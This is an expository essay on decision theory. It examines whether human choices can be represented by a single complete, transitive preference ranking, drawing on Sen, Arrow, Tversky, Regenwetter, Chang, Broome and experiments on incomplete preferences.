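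On this view, Dana prefers to picket. Her preference reflects her commitment to the strike, which favours picketing, and her dislike of arguments and need for money, which count against it. She does not choose against her preference when she pickets, because it already takes all these motives into account. Hausman would therefore reject Sen's first premise as a description of how economists *ought* to use an ordering. For Hausman, the ordering represents a person's overall evaluation, which guides her choice, and economists need separate evidence about her welfare.

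This definition keeps the explanation of action simple. Dana pickets because she prefers to, and because she believes the picket line is where she can support the strike. If commitment were separate from preference, an economist could know all her beliefs and preferences and still be unable to predict her actions. He would also need to know her commitments and how they combine with everything else.

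Sen and Hausman disagree less than their different terms suggest, since both deny that Dana's choice shows what is best for her. Economists who put every motive into a single notion of preference may still overlook the motives themselves, particularly if they take preferences as given. Hausman's proposal avoids this problem only if economists carry out its second half and study where preferences come from.

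### Whether extra utilities explain anything

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1986) proposed a more radical change in *The Case for a Multiple-Utility Conception*. He argued that people pursue at least two sources of value, pleasure and morality, and that neither reduces to the other. He foresaw the worry that once economists admit a second utility, they will need a third and a fourth, and will eventually return to one overarching utility to escape the confusion.

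The economist Timothy Brennan raised a different objection in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks* (1989). He remarks that it is hard to see what choosing means if the chooser cannot rank the options in some way. Suppose Dana gives staying at home 5 for pleasure and 1 for morality, and the picket line 1 for pleasure and 5 for morality. These numbers are consistent with either choice, so they explain neither. We also need a rule for which utility governs, or how much each one counts. But if the rule ranks all her options consistently, a single utility function can represent that ranking, and the two utilities seem to add nothing. The economist Mark Lutz defended multiple utility in a 1993 comment on Brennan's article, and Brennan replied in *The Futility of Multiple Utility* (1993).

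Isaac sides with Brennan. He recommends an "extended" utility function, which treats moral considerations as further things that people have preferences about, and he answers several of Etzioni's objections to it. Etzioni argues that a single function conceals the conflict between duty and pleasure. Isaac replies that people also agonise over choosing between a relaxing holiday and an exhilarating one, where no duty is involved, and that a second utility does not explain why either choice is hard. Etzioni also objects that an extended function turns morality into one more taste. Isaac answers with Butler's point that we can still tell selfish desires from other desires when both belong to the same person.

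Etzioni himself says that people seek a balance between their moral commitments and their pleasures, and are less likely to honour a commitment when they must give up a lot to do so. Isaac points out that this looks very much like the trade-off that a single function describes.

The case for multiple utilities is stronger when people don't balance their motives consistently. Etzioni claims that a conflict between moral and other values can leave people less able to pursue either. If he is right, two people with the same final ranking could differ in how well they act on it, and knowing their motives would help us predict this. Isaac accepts that moral motives may make behaviour inconsistent, and regards this as a question for evidence. He describes someone who has a coherent moral theory and clearly understands her own interests, but has no principle for deciding between them. If she followed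 her moral theory on some days and her interests on others, no single utility function would fit her behaviour. But a theory with two utilities wouldn't predict her behaviour either, unless it explained why her choices varied.

Finding the right motive often matters more than the number of utilities. Isaac considers people who tip in restaurants they will never visit again. We could say that they have a taste for tipping, but this explains only the tips. If they tip because they care about fair exchange, we can also expect them to behave fairly elsewhere, whether we model that concern as a second utility or as part of the first.

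### The same ranking for different reasons

Ines and Mark volunteer at a homeless shelter. Both rank the night shift first, the morning shift second and staying at home last, and for a year both have worked nights whenever they could. Ines does it because the shelter is short of staff at night, though she would rather sleep. Mark does it because he likes the night crew. We need only their shared ranking to predict who will turn up next Friday.

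Then the shelter hires extra night staff. The old crew stays on, so Mark keeps working nights, but Ines moves to mornings, where the shelter still needs help. Someone who knew only their ranking would have expected both to stay on nights, but could have predicted Ines's move by knowing their reasons too.

A defender of the single ranking can fairly reply that Ines and Mark never had the same ranking, because options need full descriptions. On this view, Ines always ranked a fully staffed night shift below the morning shift, and Mark always ranked it above. This saves the claim that one fixed ranking describes each of them. But neither had faced a fully staffed night shift, so their past choices gave no evidence of where either would rank it. To predict that, we would have had to know why they worked nights.

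## Combining motives into one ranking

Brennan argued that one utility function can replace several, as long as some rule for combining a person's motives ranks all her options consistently. Some of the most natural rules don't, even when each motive alone ranks the options consistently.

### Three jobs and no best one

Rosa has three job offers, A, B and C, and cares about pay, interest and time with her family. She can rank the jobs on each count:

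| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Interest | B | C | A |
| Family time | C | A | B |

Rosa compares the jobs two at a time and prefers whichever wins on more counts. A beats B on pay and family time, B beats C on pay and interest, and C beats A on interest and family time. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no job ranks first. Each row of the table is a complete and transitive ranking, so the cycle comes entirely from how she combines the rows.

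Some people seem to choose like this. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. On two of the three traits, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Seventeen students chose in this cycle and none in the reverse, whereas careless answers should have produced some of each. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory does not describe people's preferences even approximately. That is a broad conclusion to draw from hypothetical choices, and the other 45 students gave answers that fit a ranking.

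The philosopher George Schumm described a cycle that does not depend on a majority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, someone is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls are equally good. Similarly, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. The colours never conflict, but her preferences within each colour are already intransitive. For example, she prefers the first red ball to the second, yet finds each of them exactly as attractive as the third. If she had a transitive ranking for every colour, and the colours never conflicted, her preferences between boxes would be transitive too. Rosa's case is harder to dismiss because her separate rankings are transitive.

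She could avoid the cycle by treating every conflict between motives as a tie. She would then be indifferent between all three jobs. But she would also have to be indifferent between two jobs even if one paid twice as much and had a slightly longer commute.

### Arrow's theorem inside one person

In 1951 Arrow proved that a whole class of rules for combining rankings must fail in one way or another. He was thinking of voters, but the mathematics is the same for motives, and Steedman and Krause published a version for a single person in 1986. The rules in question take one complete and transitive ranking for each motive and return an overall ranking of three or more options. If we put motives in place of voters in the statement by Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

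- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The overall ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If every motive favours *x* over *y*, the overall ranking puts *x* above *y*. This is the Pareto principle.
- The overall ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each motive ranks those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No motive is a "dictator", meaning one whose strict preferences the overall ranking always copies.

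An election needs a rule that works for every combination of votes, since, as Holliday and Kelley point out, a constitution can't reject all the votes whenever they form an awkward pattern. Rosa could use a rule that works for fewer combinations if her motives usually agreed, for example if interesting jobs always paid well. But her three offers are ordinary, and she might meet many like them in her career.

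The Pareto principle is hard to reject. If one job pays an agent better, interests her more and is easier on her family than another, it is unclear what could count in favour of the second, unless she has left out a motive.

A dictator is much less objectionable among a person's motives than among a state's citizens, because always putting pay first isn't unfair to family time. Helen ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break ties. This makes fuel efficiency a dictator in Arrow's sense, but there is nothing wrong with her ranking. The objection is that few people rank everything this way.

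Holliday and Kelley reject the independence condition. If C were the worst job on every count and A still beat B on pay and family time, it would be reasonable to rank A above B. In Rosa's actual situation, A has the same support against B, but B has equal support against C, and C against A. If she treats the motives alike and the jobs alike, she has no more reason to put A above B than to put C above A. So whether two motives out of three are enough to rank one job above another depends on the third job. This argument is weaker for Rosa than for an electorate, because voters, unlike motives, have a claim to equal treatment.

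Independence also causes a worse problem in her case. The rule uses only rankings, so it ignores whether A pays £200 or £20,000 more than B. Giving each motive a utility function does not help if each has its own arbitrary zero and unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because Rosa needs to compare a gain in pay with a loss of family time. Such comparisons are controversial between different people, and it isn't obvious that strong feelings should count for more in an election. But people routinely make them among their own motives, as Rosa does whenever she asks whether a pay rise is worth a longer commute.

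One could instead drop the requirement that the overall ranking be complete and transitive. If Rosa ranks one job above another only when all her motives agree, she leaves some pairs unranked but meets the other conditions. One could also forbid only cycles rather than require full transitivity, but this helps little. Holliday and Kelley cite a 1977 theorem by Blau and Deb that applies when there are at least as many options as motives, the rule treats options alike, and extra support never harms an option. Under these conditions, independence and the ban on cycles together give some motive a veto, meaning that if it favours *x* over *y*, the overall ranking never puts *y* above *x*.

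### Adding up the motives

Suppose, then, that Rosa can score each job for each motive on a common scale:

| | Pay | Interest | Family time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 3 | 17 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

These scores agree with her three original rankings, but adding them up puts B first, A second and C third. A beats B on two counts by 3 points each, but B's 7-point lead on interest is larger than those two leads combined. There can be no cycle, because each job has one total and the ordering of totals is transitive. If family time mattered twice as much, she would double that column, and A would come first with 22, ahead of B with 20 and C with 19. Any fixed set of weights gives a complete and transitive ranking.

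Adding scores for different motives requires a common scale, and it also requires that the value of a gain for one motive not depend on the others. If free evenings are worth more to Rosa when she can afford to go out, no separate scores for pay and family time will add up correctly. She might still have a single ranking, but it wouldn't be a weighted sum.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which overall utility must be a weighted sum. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, gives the theorem for a society, but it also applies to Rosa's motives. Suppose her options include lotteries, and her preferences by each motive and overall satisfy the axioms for choice under risk. Suppose also that if one lottery is at least as good as another by every motive, it is at least as good overall. Then her overall utility must be a weighted sum of her utilities for pay, interest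 and family time.

If two lotteries have the same expected utility by every motive, the last condition makes Rosa indifferent between them, so her overall utility depends only on the three separate utilities. A coin toss between two jobs has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each motive and overall. The function that connects the separate utilities to the overall one must therefore map midpoints to midpoints. Given the continuity that the axioms supply, this function must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant.

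Rosa might reasonably reject one of these conditions. Suppose one coin toss gives her either a job that is excellent for both pay and family time or one that is terrible for both. Another gives her either excellent pay with terrible family time or terrible pay with excellent family time. Both tosses offer the same even chance of excellent or terrible pay, and the same even chance of excellent or terrible family time, so Harsanyi's conditions require her to be indifferent between them. But she may care that the second toss guarantees that one part of her life will go well.

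### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem implies that weights exist but doesn't determine what they are. The weights mean nothing until the scales are fixed, because Rosa could double all her scores for interest, halve the weight on interest and keep the same ranking. Danan also notes that the weights may change arbitrarily when the preferences they combine change. Mongin ruled this out in 1994 by assuming that one rule applies to every possible set of utility functions. If that rule also ranks any two options using only the utilities of those two, the weights must be the same for every set.

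Rosa could try to discover her weights by asking how much pay she would give up for another evening at home. If the answer is about the same at different salaries, she has found a rate of exchange. An observer could try to infer the rate from the jobs she has taken before. Both methods assume that the rate already exists. The philosopher Robert Nozick held instead that reasons do not come with weights, and that we assign the weights in the course of deciding. If so, Rosa's choice of B would not reveal an earlier ranking, though it might commit her to one from then on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers go further and hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, so that the setting and the wording affect the result.

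Changing one weight in a single comparison can bring the cycle back. With equal weights, Rosa prefers B to A and A to C. But B is the worst job for family time and C is the best, and the contrast may be hard to ignore when she compares them directly. If she triples the weight of family time for that comparison only, C beats B by 26 to 23. She now prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B.

We also can no longer predict Rosa's choices unless we know what sets the weights. When two jobs each have some advantage over the other, her scores are consistent with her choosing either one, as was true of Dana's scores for pleasure and morality.

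### Several rankings instead of one

Perhaps Rosa never combines her motives, but acts on different rankings on different occasions. In 2002 the economists Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler studied how many rankings are needed to explain a pattern of choices this way. A set of rankings explains a choice if at least one of them places the chosen option above every other option available.

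Any pattern of single choices has an explanation of this kind, and for n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough. Let the spare be any option that the agent does not choose when everything is on offer. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and the spare second. If she chooses one of the other options, the ranking that starts with it explains her choice. If she chooses the spare, at least one other option must be missing from the set, and the ranking that starts with the missing option explains her choice.

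Suppose Rosa chooses job A over B, B over C and C over A, and takes A when all three are available. Two rankings, A > C > B and B > C > A, account for these choices, because each job she chooses is the highest-ranked one available in at least one of them. The first is not her ranking by pay, interest or family time. It fits only because two rankings can fit any pattern of choices among three jobs.

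A theory that gives people several rankings can therefore be wrong only if it limits the number of rankings or specifies in advance when each one applies. For example, a limit of two rankings would rule out some patterns of choice if Rosa had twenty jobs to choose from.

### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles in the laboratory. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles, each with a chance of winning a prize and otherwise paying nothing:

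| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The prize was shown on a card as a number, but the chance was shown only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to follow a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. They would choose the gamble with the better chance if the chances differed by more than some threshold, and otherwise the one with the bigger prize. They would then choose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *e* for the prize, but *e* over *a* for the chance, which completes a cycle. Helen's rule for cars never leads to a cycle because it has no threshold.

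Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight whose choices leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each student faced every pair 20 times, mixed with other gambles, and played one chosen gamble per session for real money. One student chose *a* over *b* in 75% of trials, *b* over *c* in 85%, *c* over *d* in 80% and *d* over *e* in 85%, but *a* over *e* in only 15%. Six students' majority choices contained a cycle, always in the predicted direction. Another student described the threshold rule almost exactly when Tversky interviewed him, but doubted that it could make his choices intransitive.

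The same thing can happen outside the laboratory. Tversky imagines a man buying a car for $2,089. He adds power steering because it seems worth the small extra cost, then adds a radio, power brakes and other extras for the same reason, until the price reaches $2,593. He may then prefer the plain car to the one with all the extras. Most people would never notice this inconsistency, because they rarely compare the last option with the first.

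Tversky accepted that a trader could drain money from someone with cyclic preferences, but he doubted that the students were irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice, and he had designed these gambles to exploit that habit.

People can also end up in a cycle without ignoring anything. Suppose Rosa compares two jobs one motive at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. Tversky proved that if there are three or more motives, and a larger difference always counts for more, this procedure is transitive in general only when each difference counts in proportion to its size. In that case it gives the same ranking as a weighted sum. Suppose Rosa instead takes the cube root of each difference between her scores, so that a difference of 8 counts only twice as much as a difference of 1. On the scores above, A beats B by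 0.97, B beats C by 1.71, and C beats A by 0.35. This is her original cycle, even though she has used all the information in the table. Counting how many motives favour each job is the extreme case, in which the size of a difference doesn't matter.

### When choices vary

Tversky's students did not choose the same way every time, and nor do most people. To apply transitivity to them, we need a version for probabilities. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that someone chooses *x* when offered *x* and *y*. The two standard versions start from the same assumption, that *P*(*x*, *y*) and *P*(*y*, *z*) are both at least ½:

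- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that *P*(*x*, *z*) is also at least ½.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that *P*(*x*, *z*) is at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities.

If someone chooses *x* over *y* 60% of the time and *y* over *z* 80% of the time, the weak version requires her to choose *x* over *z* at least half the time, and the strong version requires at least 80%. Tversky tested the weak version, and by his calculations five of the eight students violated it by more than chance could explain.

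Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. They describe an adviser who meets her student three times a week at whichever of two places is nearer. She teaches beside the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, the library (B) on Wednesdays, and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. Her rankings by distance on the three days are A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, the same three as in Rosa's table. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. But her preferences on any given day can't form a cycle, because she ranks the places by distance.

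Their own model, a mixture model, supposes that a person draws one transitive ranking at each choice, with fixed probabilities, and follows it. This still restricts what she can do. Every ranking that puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* also puts *x* above *z*, which implies that

*P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − *P*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

This condition is called the triangle inequality. The adviser only just satisfies it, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Another adviser chooses A over B in 90% of cases, B over C in 90%, and A over C in 70%. He passes the weak test but fails this one, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce his choices. With up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits the mixture model exactly when it satisfies all the triangle inequalities.

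### Testing the mixture model

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. The student whose choices appear above broke six of the triangle inequalities, but by amounts that could easily arise by chance with 20 trials per pair. Only one of the eight students departed significantly from the model. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people, and found significant departures in four, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the experiment with modern prizes and two further sets of gambles, using 18 students not selected in advance. Only one student's choices conflicted with the model, and they did so for two of the three sets.

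If Regenwetter and colleagues are right, Tversky's students had transitive preferences throughout, but not fixed ones. The model defends transitivity by letting a person switch among 120 rankings of five gambles from one trial to the next. It does not explain why she switches, whereas we can tell exactly where the adviser will be on Friday from her timetable. Regenwetter and colleagues also concede that a mixture of *intransitive* preferences might fit the same data.

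Later work has not settled the matter. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent attempts failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. But in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues fitted a simple model of attribute-by-attribute comparison to Tversky's data and six replications. They found that the model described most participants very well, and that many of these participants had predictable cycles in their majority choices.

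The number of violations found also depends on the statistical method. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's test and found that only one of his eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 2014 Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober instead compared how well the data supported models with and without this restriction. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that this comparison gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight students, and against the triangle inequalities for three. Across four replications, similar comparisons gave strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter of the participants.

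These participants are the best evidence for real cycles, since no mixture of transitive rankings easily explains their choices. They are a minority, and Tversky designed the gambles in these experiments to produce cycles, so their number is a poor guide to how often people choose in cycles elsewhere.

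## Options that an agent cannot rank

Job B scores highest when Rosa's three motives count equally, and job A scores highest when family time counts double. If she has no reason to favour either weighting, she may have no ranking of A and B, although she can rule out C because it comes last under both. Her preferences are then incomplete, like those of Nora's brother about city and country life, so no single utility function can represent them.

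### Ties, gaps and undiscovered preferences

Someone who shrugs when asked to choose between two options may be indifferent, so that either would suit her equally well. She may prefer one but not have realised it yet. Or she may have no ranking of the two to discover, even as equals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by how a person could complete them. If she only lacks knowledge or has not thought enough, there is one right way to fill the gap, and she may have had a complete ranking all along. In other cases she could fill the gap in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. In a third kind of case she cannot fill it, because she has no way to weigh the advantages of one option against those of the other. For example, she may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

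Many gaps in a preference ordering make no difference to what people do. A diner who knows she wants the risotto doesn't need to rank the rest of the menu. A gap matters when no other available option is better than either of the unranked ones.

### The small-improvement argument

We can't tell a gap from a tie by making someone choose, since she will pick something in either case. We can learn more by improving one option slightly. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example in 1986, about a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose Maya faces this choice, and the law firm offers another £500 a year. The argument runs as follows:

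1. Maya does not prefer law to music, or music to law.
2. She prefers law with the extra £500 to law without it.
3. She does not prefer law with the extra £500 to music.
4. If she were indifferent between law and music, she would prefer law with the extra £500 to music, because she would prefer it to something exactly as good as music.
5. So she is not indifferent between law and music. Since she doesn't prefer either, her preferences are incomplete.

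According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and the psychologist Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

Step 4 relies on the disputable assumption that indifference combines transitively with preference. Imagine a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next and still prefer the first to the last. Perhaps £500 is likewise too small a difference for Maya to notice when she compares two very different lives. But she does notice it when she compares the two law jobs, and for many people in her position £2,000 would not settle the choice between the two lives either. A large enough rise probably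 would, so the gap in her ranking has limits.

### Four explanations

Philosophers usually apply the argument to value and ask which career is *better* rather than which one Maya prefers. They have given at least four explanations of why the rise doesn't settle the question.

Raz's own explanation is that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. An opponent can object that Maya then has no basis for her choice. Raz answers that she has good reasons for each career, and those reasons support whichever she chooses. This fits a rule that Sen called maximisation, which requires only that no other option be better than the one she chooses. A stricter rule, requiring an option at least as good as every other, would leave her with no justified choice.

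Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways in which two things can compare. They can also be what she calls on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with every sculptor further up the series, including Michelangelo.

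Someone who believes in incomparability has little reason to grant that principle. According to *Parity and Comparability*, the principle may beg the question, because it leaves hardly any room for incomparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether the argument is a sorites, like the one that "proves" a single grain of sand is a heap by removing grains one at a time from a real heap. If so, each step could seem plausible even though the conclusion is false.

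Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. In the same way, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career for Maya. Broome supports this with what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose Maya's legal salary rises a pound at a time, from a level at which law is incomparable with music to one at which law is clearly better. We would expect the border between these two ranges to be vague. On that border, it would be false that music is better but not false that law is better. The principle then implies that law is better, so the border disappears. Broome concludes that incomparability cannot coexist with vagueness, and that we should give up incomparability because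 vagueness is undeniable.

Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to Broome's collapsing principle, including a new one from Gustafsson (2013). But Gustafsson also argues that the small-improvement argument fails even without the principle, because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. Chang agrees that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She objects, though, that we can settle borderline cases of baldness by deciding how to use the word, whereas Maya could stipulate a meaning for "better career" and still wonder which career to choose.

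The last explanation is ignorance. One career is better, or they are equal, but Maya doesn't know which. If she thinks that either could be better by the equivalent of £20,000 a year, another £500 will hardly change her mind. On this explanation, the ranking is complete, and step 1 or step 3 is false. This is plausible when Maya knows little about the two lives. It is less plausible if she has tried both and still can't decide, because it is hard to say what fact she is missing. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that such comparisons are imprecise and would remain so even if we knew all the facts.

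One career could perhaps be better for Maya even if she could never find out. Preferences are different, because a preference that never shows up in her choices, feelings or considered judgements does little to explain her behaviour. If she has a hidden preference, careful reflection should lead her to the same answer each time, whereas a gap in her preferences could lead her to choose law on one occasion and music on another.

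A person can prefer one of two options even when neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Maya could then prefer music while her sister prefers law, and both could have complete rankings without either being mistaken. The argument does not show that Maya's own preferences are incomplete unless her attitudes fit its premises.

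### Several utility functions at once

One utility function cannot represent a gap, but a set of them can. In a multi-utility representation, an agent weakly prefers *x* to *y* exactly when every function in the set gives *x* at least as high a number as *y*. Suppose two functions represent Maya's preferences:

| | Music | Law | Law with £500 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 6 | 7 |
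| Second function | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Both functions rank law with the extra £500 above law without it, so Maya prefers the better-paid law job. But they rank music and law differently, with or without the extra £500, so she has no preference between music and either law job. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

Preferences of this kind are always transitive, because if every function puts *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then every function puts *x* at least as high as *z*. They are complete only if no two functions rank a pair of options in opposite orders. Maya's two functions could stand for two motives or for two ways of weighing the same motives, like Rosa's two weightings of family time.

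The economist Robert Aumann developed this approach in 1962 by dropping completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choice under risk, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended it in 2004. The agent prefers one lottery to another only if its expected utility is higher under all her utility functions. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, contrast this with a model by the economist Truman Bewley, in which the agent has one utility function but a set of probability distributions. Aumann's agent is unsure how much risk she is willing to take, for example, whereas Bewley's is unsure how likely she is to win.

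The representation also gives an answer to a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare posed in 2010. Suppose Maya can choose between two tickets, and a coin toss determines what she gets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | Law with £500 more | Music with £500 more |
| Ticket Y | Music | Law |

However the coin lands, she cannot rank what X and Y would give her. This makes it hard to say why X is better, yet X guarantees her an extra £500 and Y doesn't. Hare thinks she should take X, and the multi-utility rule gives the same answer. If £500 adds one point to either career, X averages 9 to Y's 8 on the first function and 7 to Y's 6 on the second.

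### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes the same structure as a committee. He imagines an agent that prefers a pizza with either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and one with both toppings to one with either alone. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms, or the reverse. If it were indifferent between them, it would make either swap when doing so was free.

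A committee of two can reproduce these preferences. One member scores any pizza with pepperoni 1 and all others 0, and the other does the same for mushrooms. The agent accepts a trade only if at least one member gains and neither loses. It will therefore trade a plain pizza for a pepperoni one, but it won't then trade pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member would lose.

The agent's final choice depends on where it began and on the order of the offers. If it starts with a plain pizza and someone offers pepperoni first, it takes the pepperoni and turns down mushroom later. If the offers come in the other order, it ends up with mushroom. Someone who saw only one of these sequences might think the agent had a favourite topping.

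We could still give the pizzas numbers that match all the agent's preferences, such as 0 for plain, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. But we could also swap the 1 and the 2. Either version adds a preference that the agent doesn't have, and wrongly predicts that the agent will trade one topping for the other.

A dislike of swapping could explain why an agent with a single ranking refuses to trade in either direction, but such an agent should also refuse to exchange its pepperoni pizza for a very slightly better one. The committee would accept that trade. However, the committee's veto rule doesn't always determine which trade the agent makes. If the agent has a plain pizza and someone offers it a choice of pepperoni or mushroom, the rule permits both trades.

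Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, and that a finite committee is enough for finitely many options. The committee is only a description, so someone can have incomplete preferences without having inner members who vote. In a market, the members are real traders, each of whom can refuse a deal that would leave him worse off. Wentworth also bets that a full scan of a human brain would show something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to one, but his result is no evidence for this, because it would hold whatever the scan showed. He first argued that nobody can exploit such a committee, and later that its members would do better to make deals with one another.

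### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Most experiments on choice force participants to pick an option, so a person who cannot rank the options produces the same data as a person with a preference. An experimenter could add an "I don't know" button, but she would then have to decide what people receive when they press it. If a coin toss decides which option they get, they may press the button because they like coin tosses, even if they can rank the options.

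In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) measured how often people chose the coin toss. Participants made 21 choices between two urns, each containing 100 balls, all red or black, and could win €15 by drawing their chosen colour. The first urn held 100 red balls in the first choice, 95 in the second, and so on down to none. The second urn held an unknown mixture that never changed. In each choice, participants could instead say they were indifferent and let chance select the urn.

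On the standard models, a participant with complete preferences treats the second urn as equivalent to one particular chance of winning. The first urn can match that chance in at most one of the 21 choices, so she should report indifference at most once. But if she thinks her chance with the second urn could be anything from 33% to 47%, she may be unable to rank the urns when the first offers 35%, 40% or 45%.

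Cettolin and Riedl tested 55 people and set aside 20 who had made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list. Of the remaining 35, 48% chose the coin toss more than once. In a new group, for whom a sure €7.50 replaced the second urn, only about 10% did so. Carelessness and an inability to notice small differences are therefore unlikely explanations. For a third group, the prize for the second urn rose to €20, and people chose the coin toss at higher chances of winning from the first urn, as one would expect if their preferences were incomplete.

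Some participants may have been able to rank the urns but preferred a coin toss between them to either one. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a task to separate this possibility from incomplete preferences. About half of the people with the unusual pattern behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. Roughly half of all participants showed the pattern, so perhaps a quarter gave clear signs of incomplete preferences.

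Nielsen and Rigotti avoided the coin toss. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later was a verb. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know. A computer program estimated each participant's preferences from her answers, ignoring the comparisons where she said she didn't know. If one of these answers determined her bonus, she received the gamble that the program predicted she would prefer in some other comparison. She therefore had a reason to rank the gambles when she knew her preference, and to say that she didn't know when she didn't.

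About 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti offered two identical gambles, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and gaps between gambles with very different ones, much as Maya finds it hard to compare two very different careers.

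In further groups, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants the exact probability of winning. The share who ever reported a gap, 37%, hardly changed. They conclude that most gaps come from unsettled tastes, as in Aumann's model, rather than unsettled beliefs, as in Bewley's. Cettolin and Riedl's results point towards beliefs, since repeated coin tosses almost vanished when they removed the urn with unknown contents. The studies' different measures help reconcile these findings. Nielsen and Rigotti count a person's preferences as incomplete if she reports even one gap in 50 comparisons, whereas Cettolin and Riedl's test detects only gaps wide enough to cover several neighbouring choices.

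Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also made the same 50 comparisons with only the first two answers available. They violated transitivity far more often when they had to choose, and the gaps and ties they had reported accounted for about a third of the violations. Even where they had stated a clear preference, they reversed it in 14% of cases. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people don't know they have, and by this measure 95% of participants had at least one. But someone who slipped at random in 14% of her answers would almost certainly reverse at least one of 40 or more preferences, so the 95% figure alone is weak evidence of such gaps. People also reversed their preferences most often in the comparisons where others most often said they didn't know. This supports the suggestion, although hard questions could also produce more mistakes.

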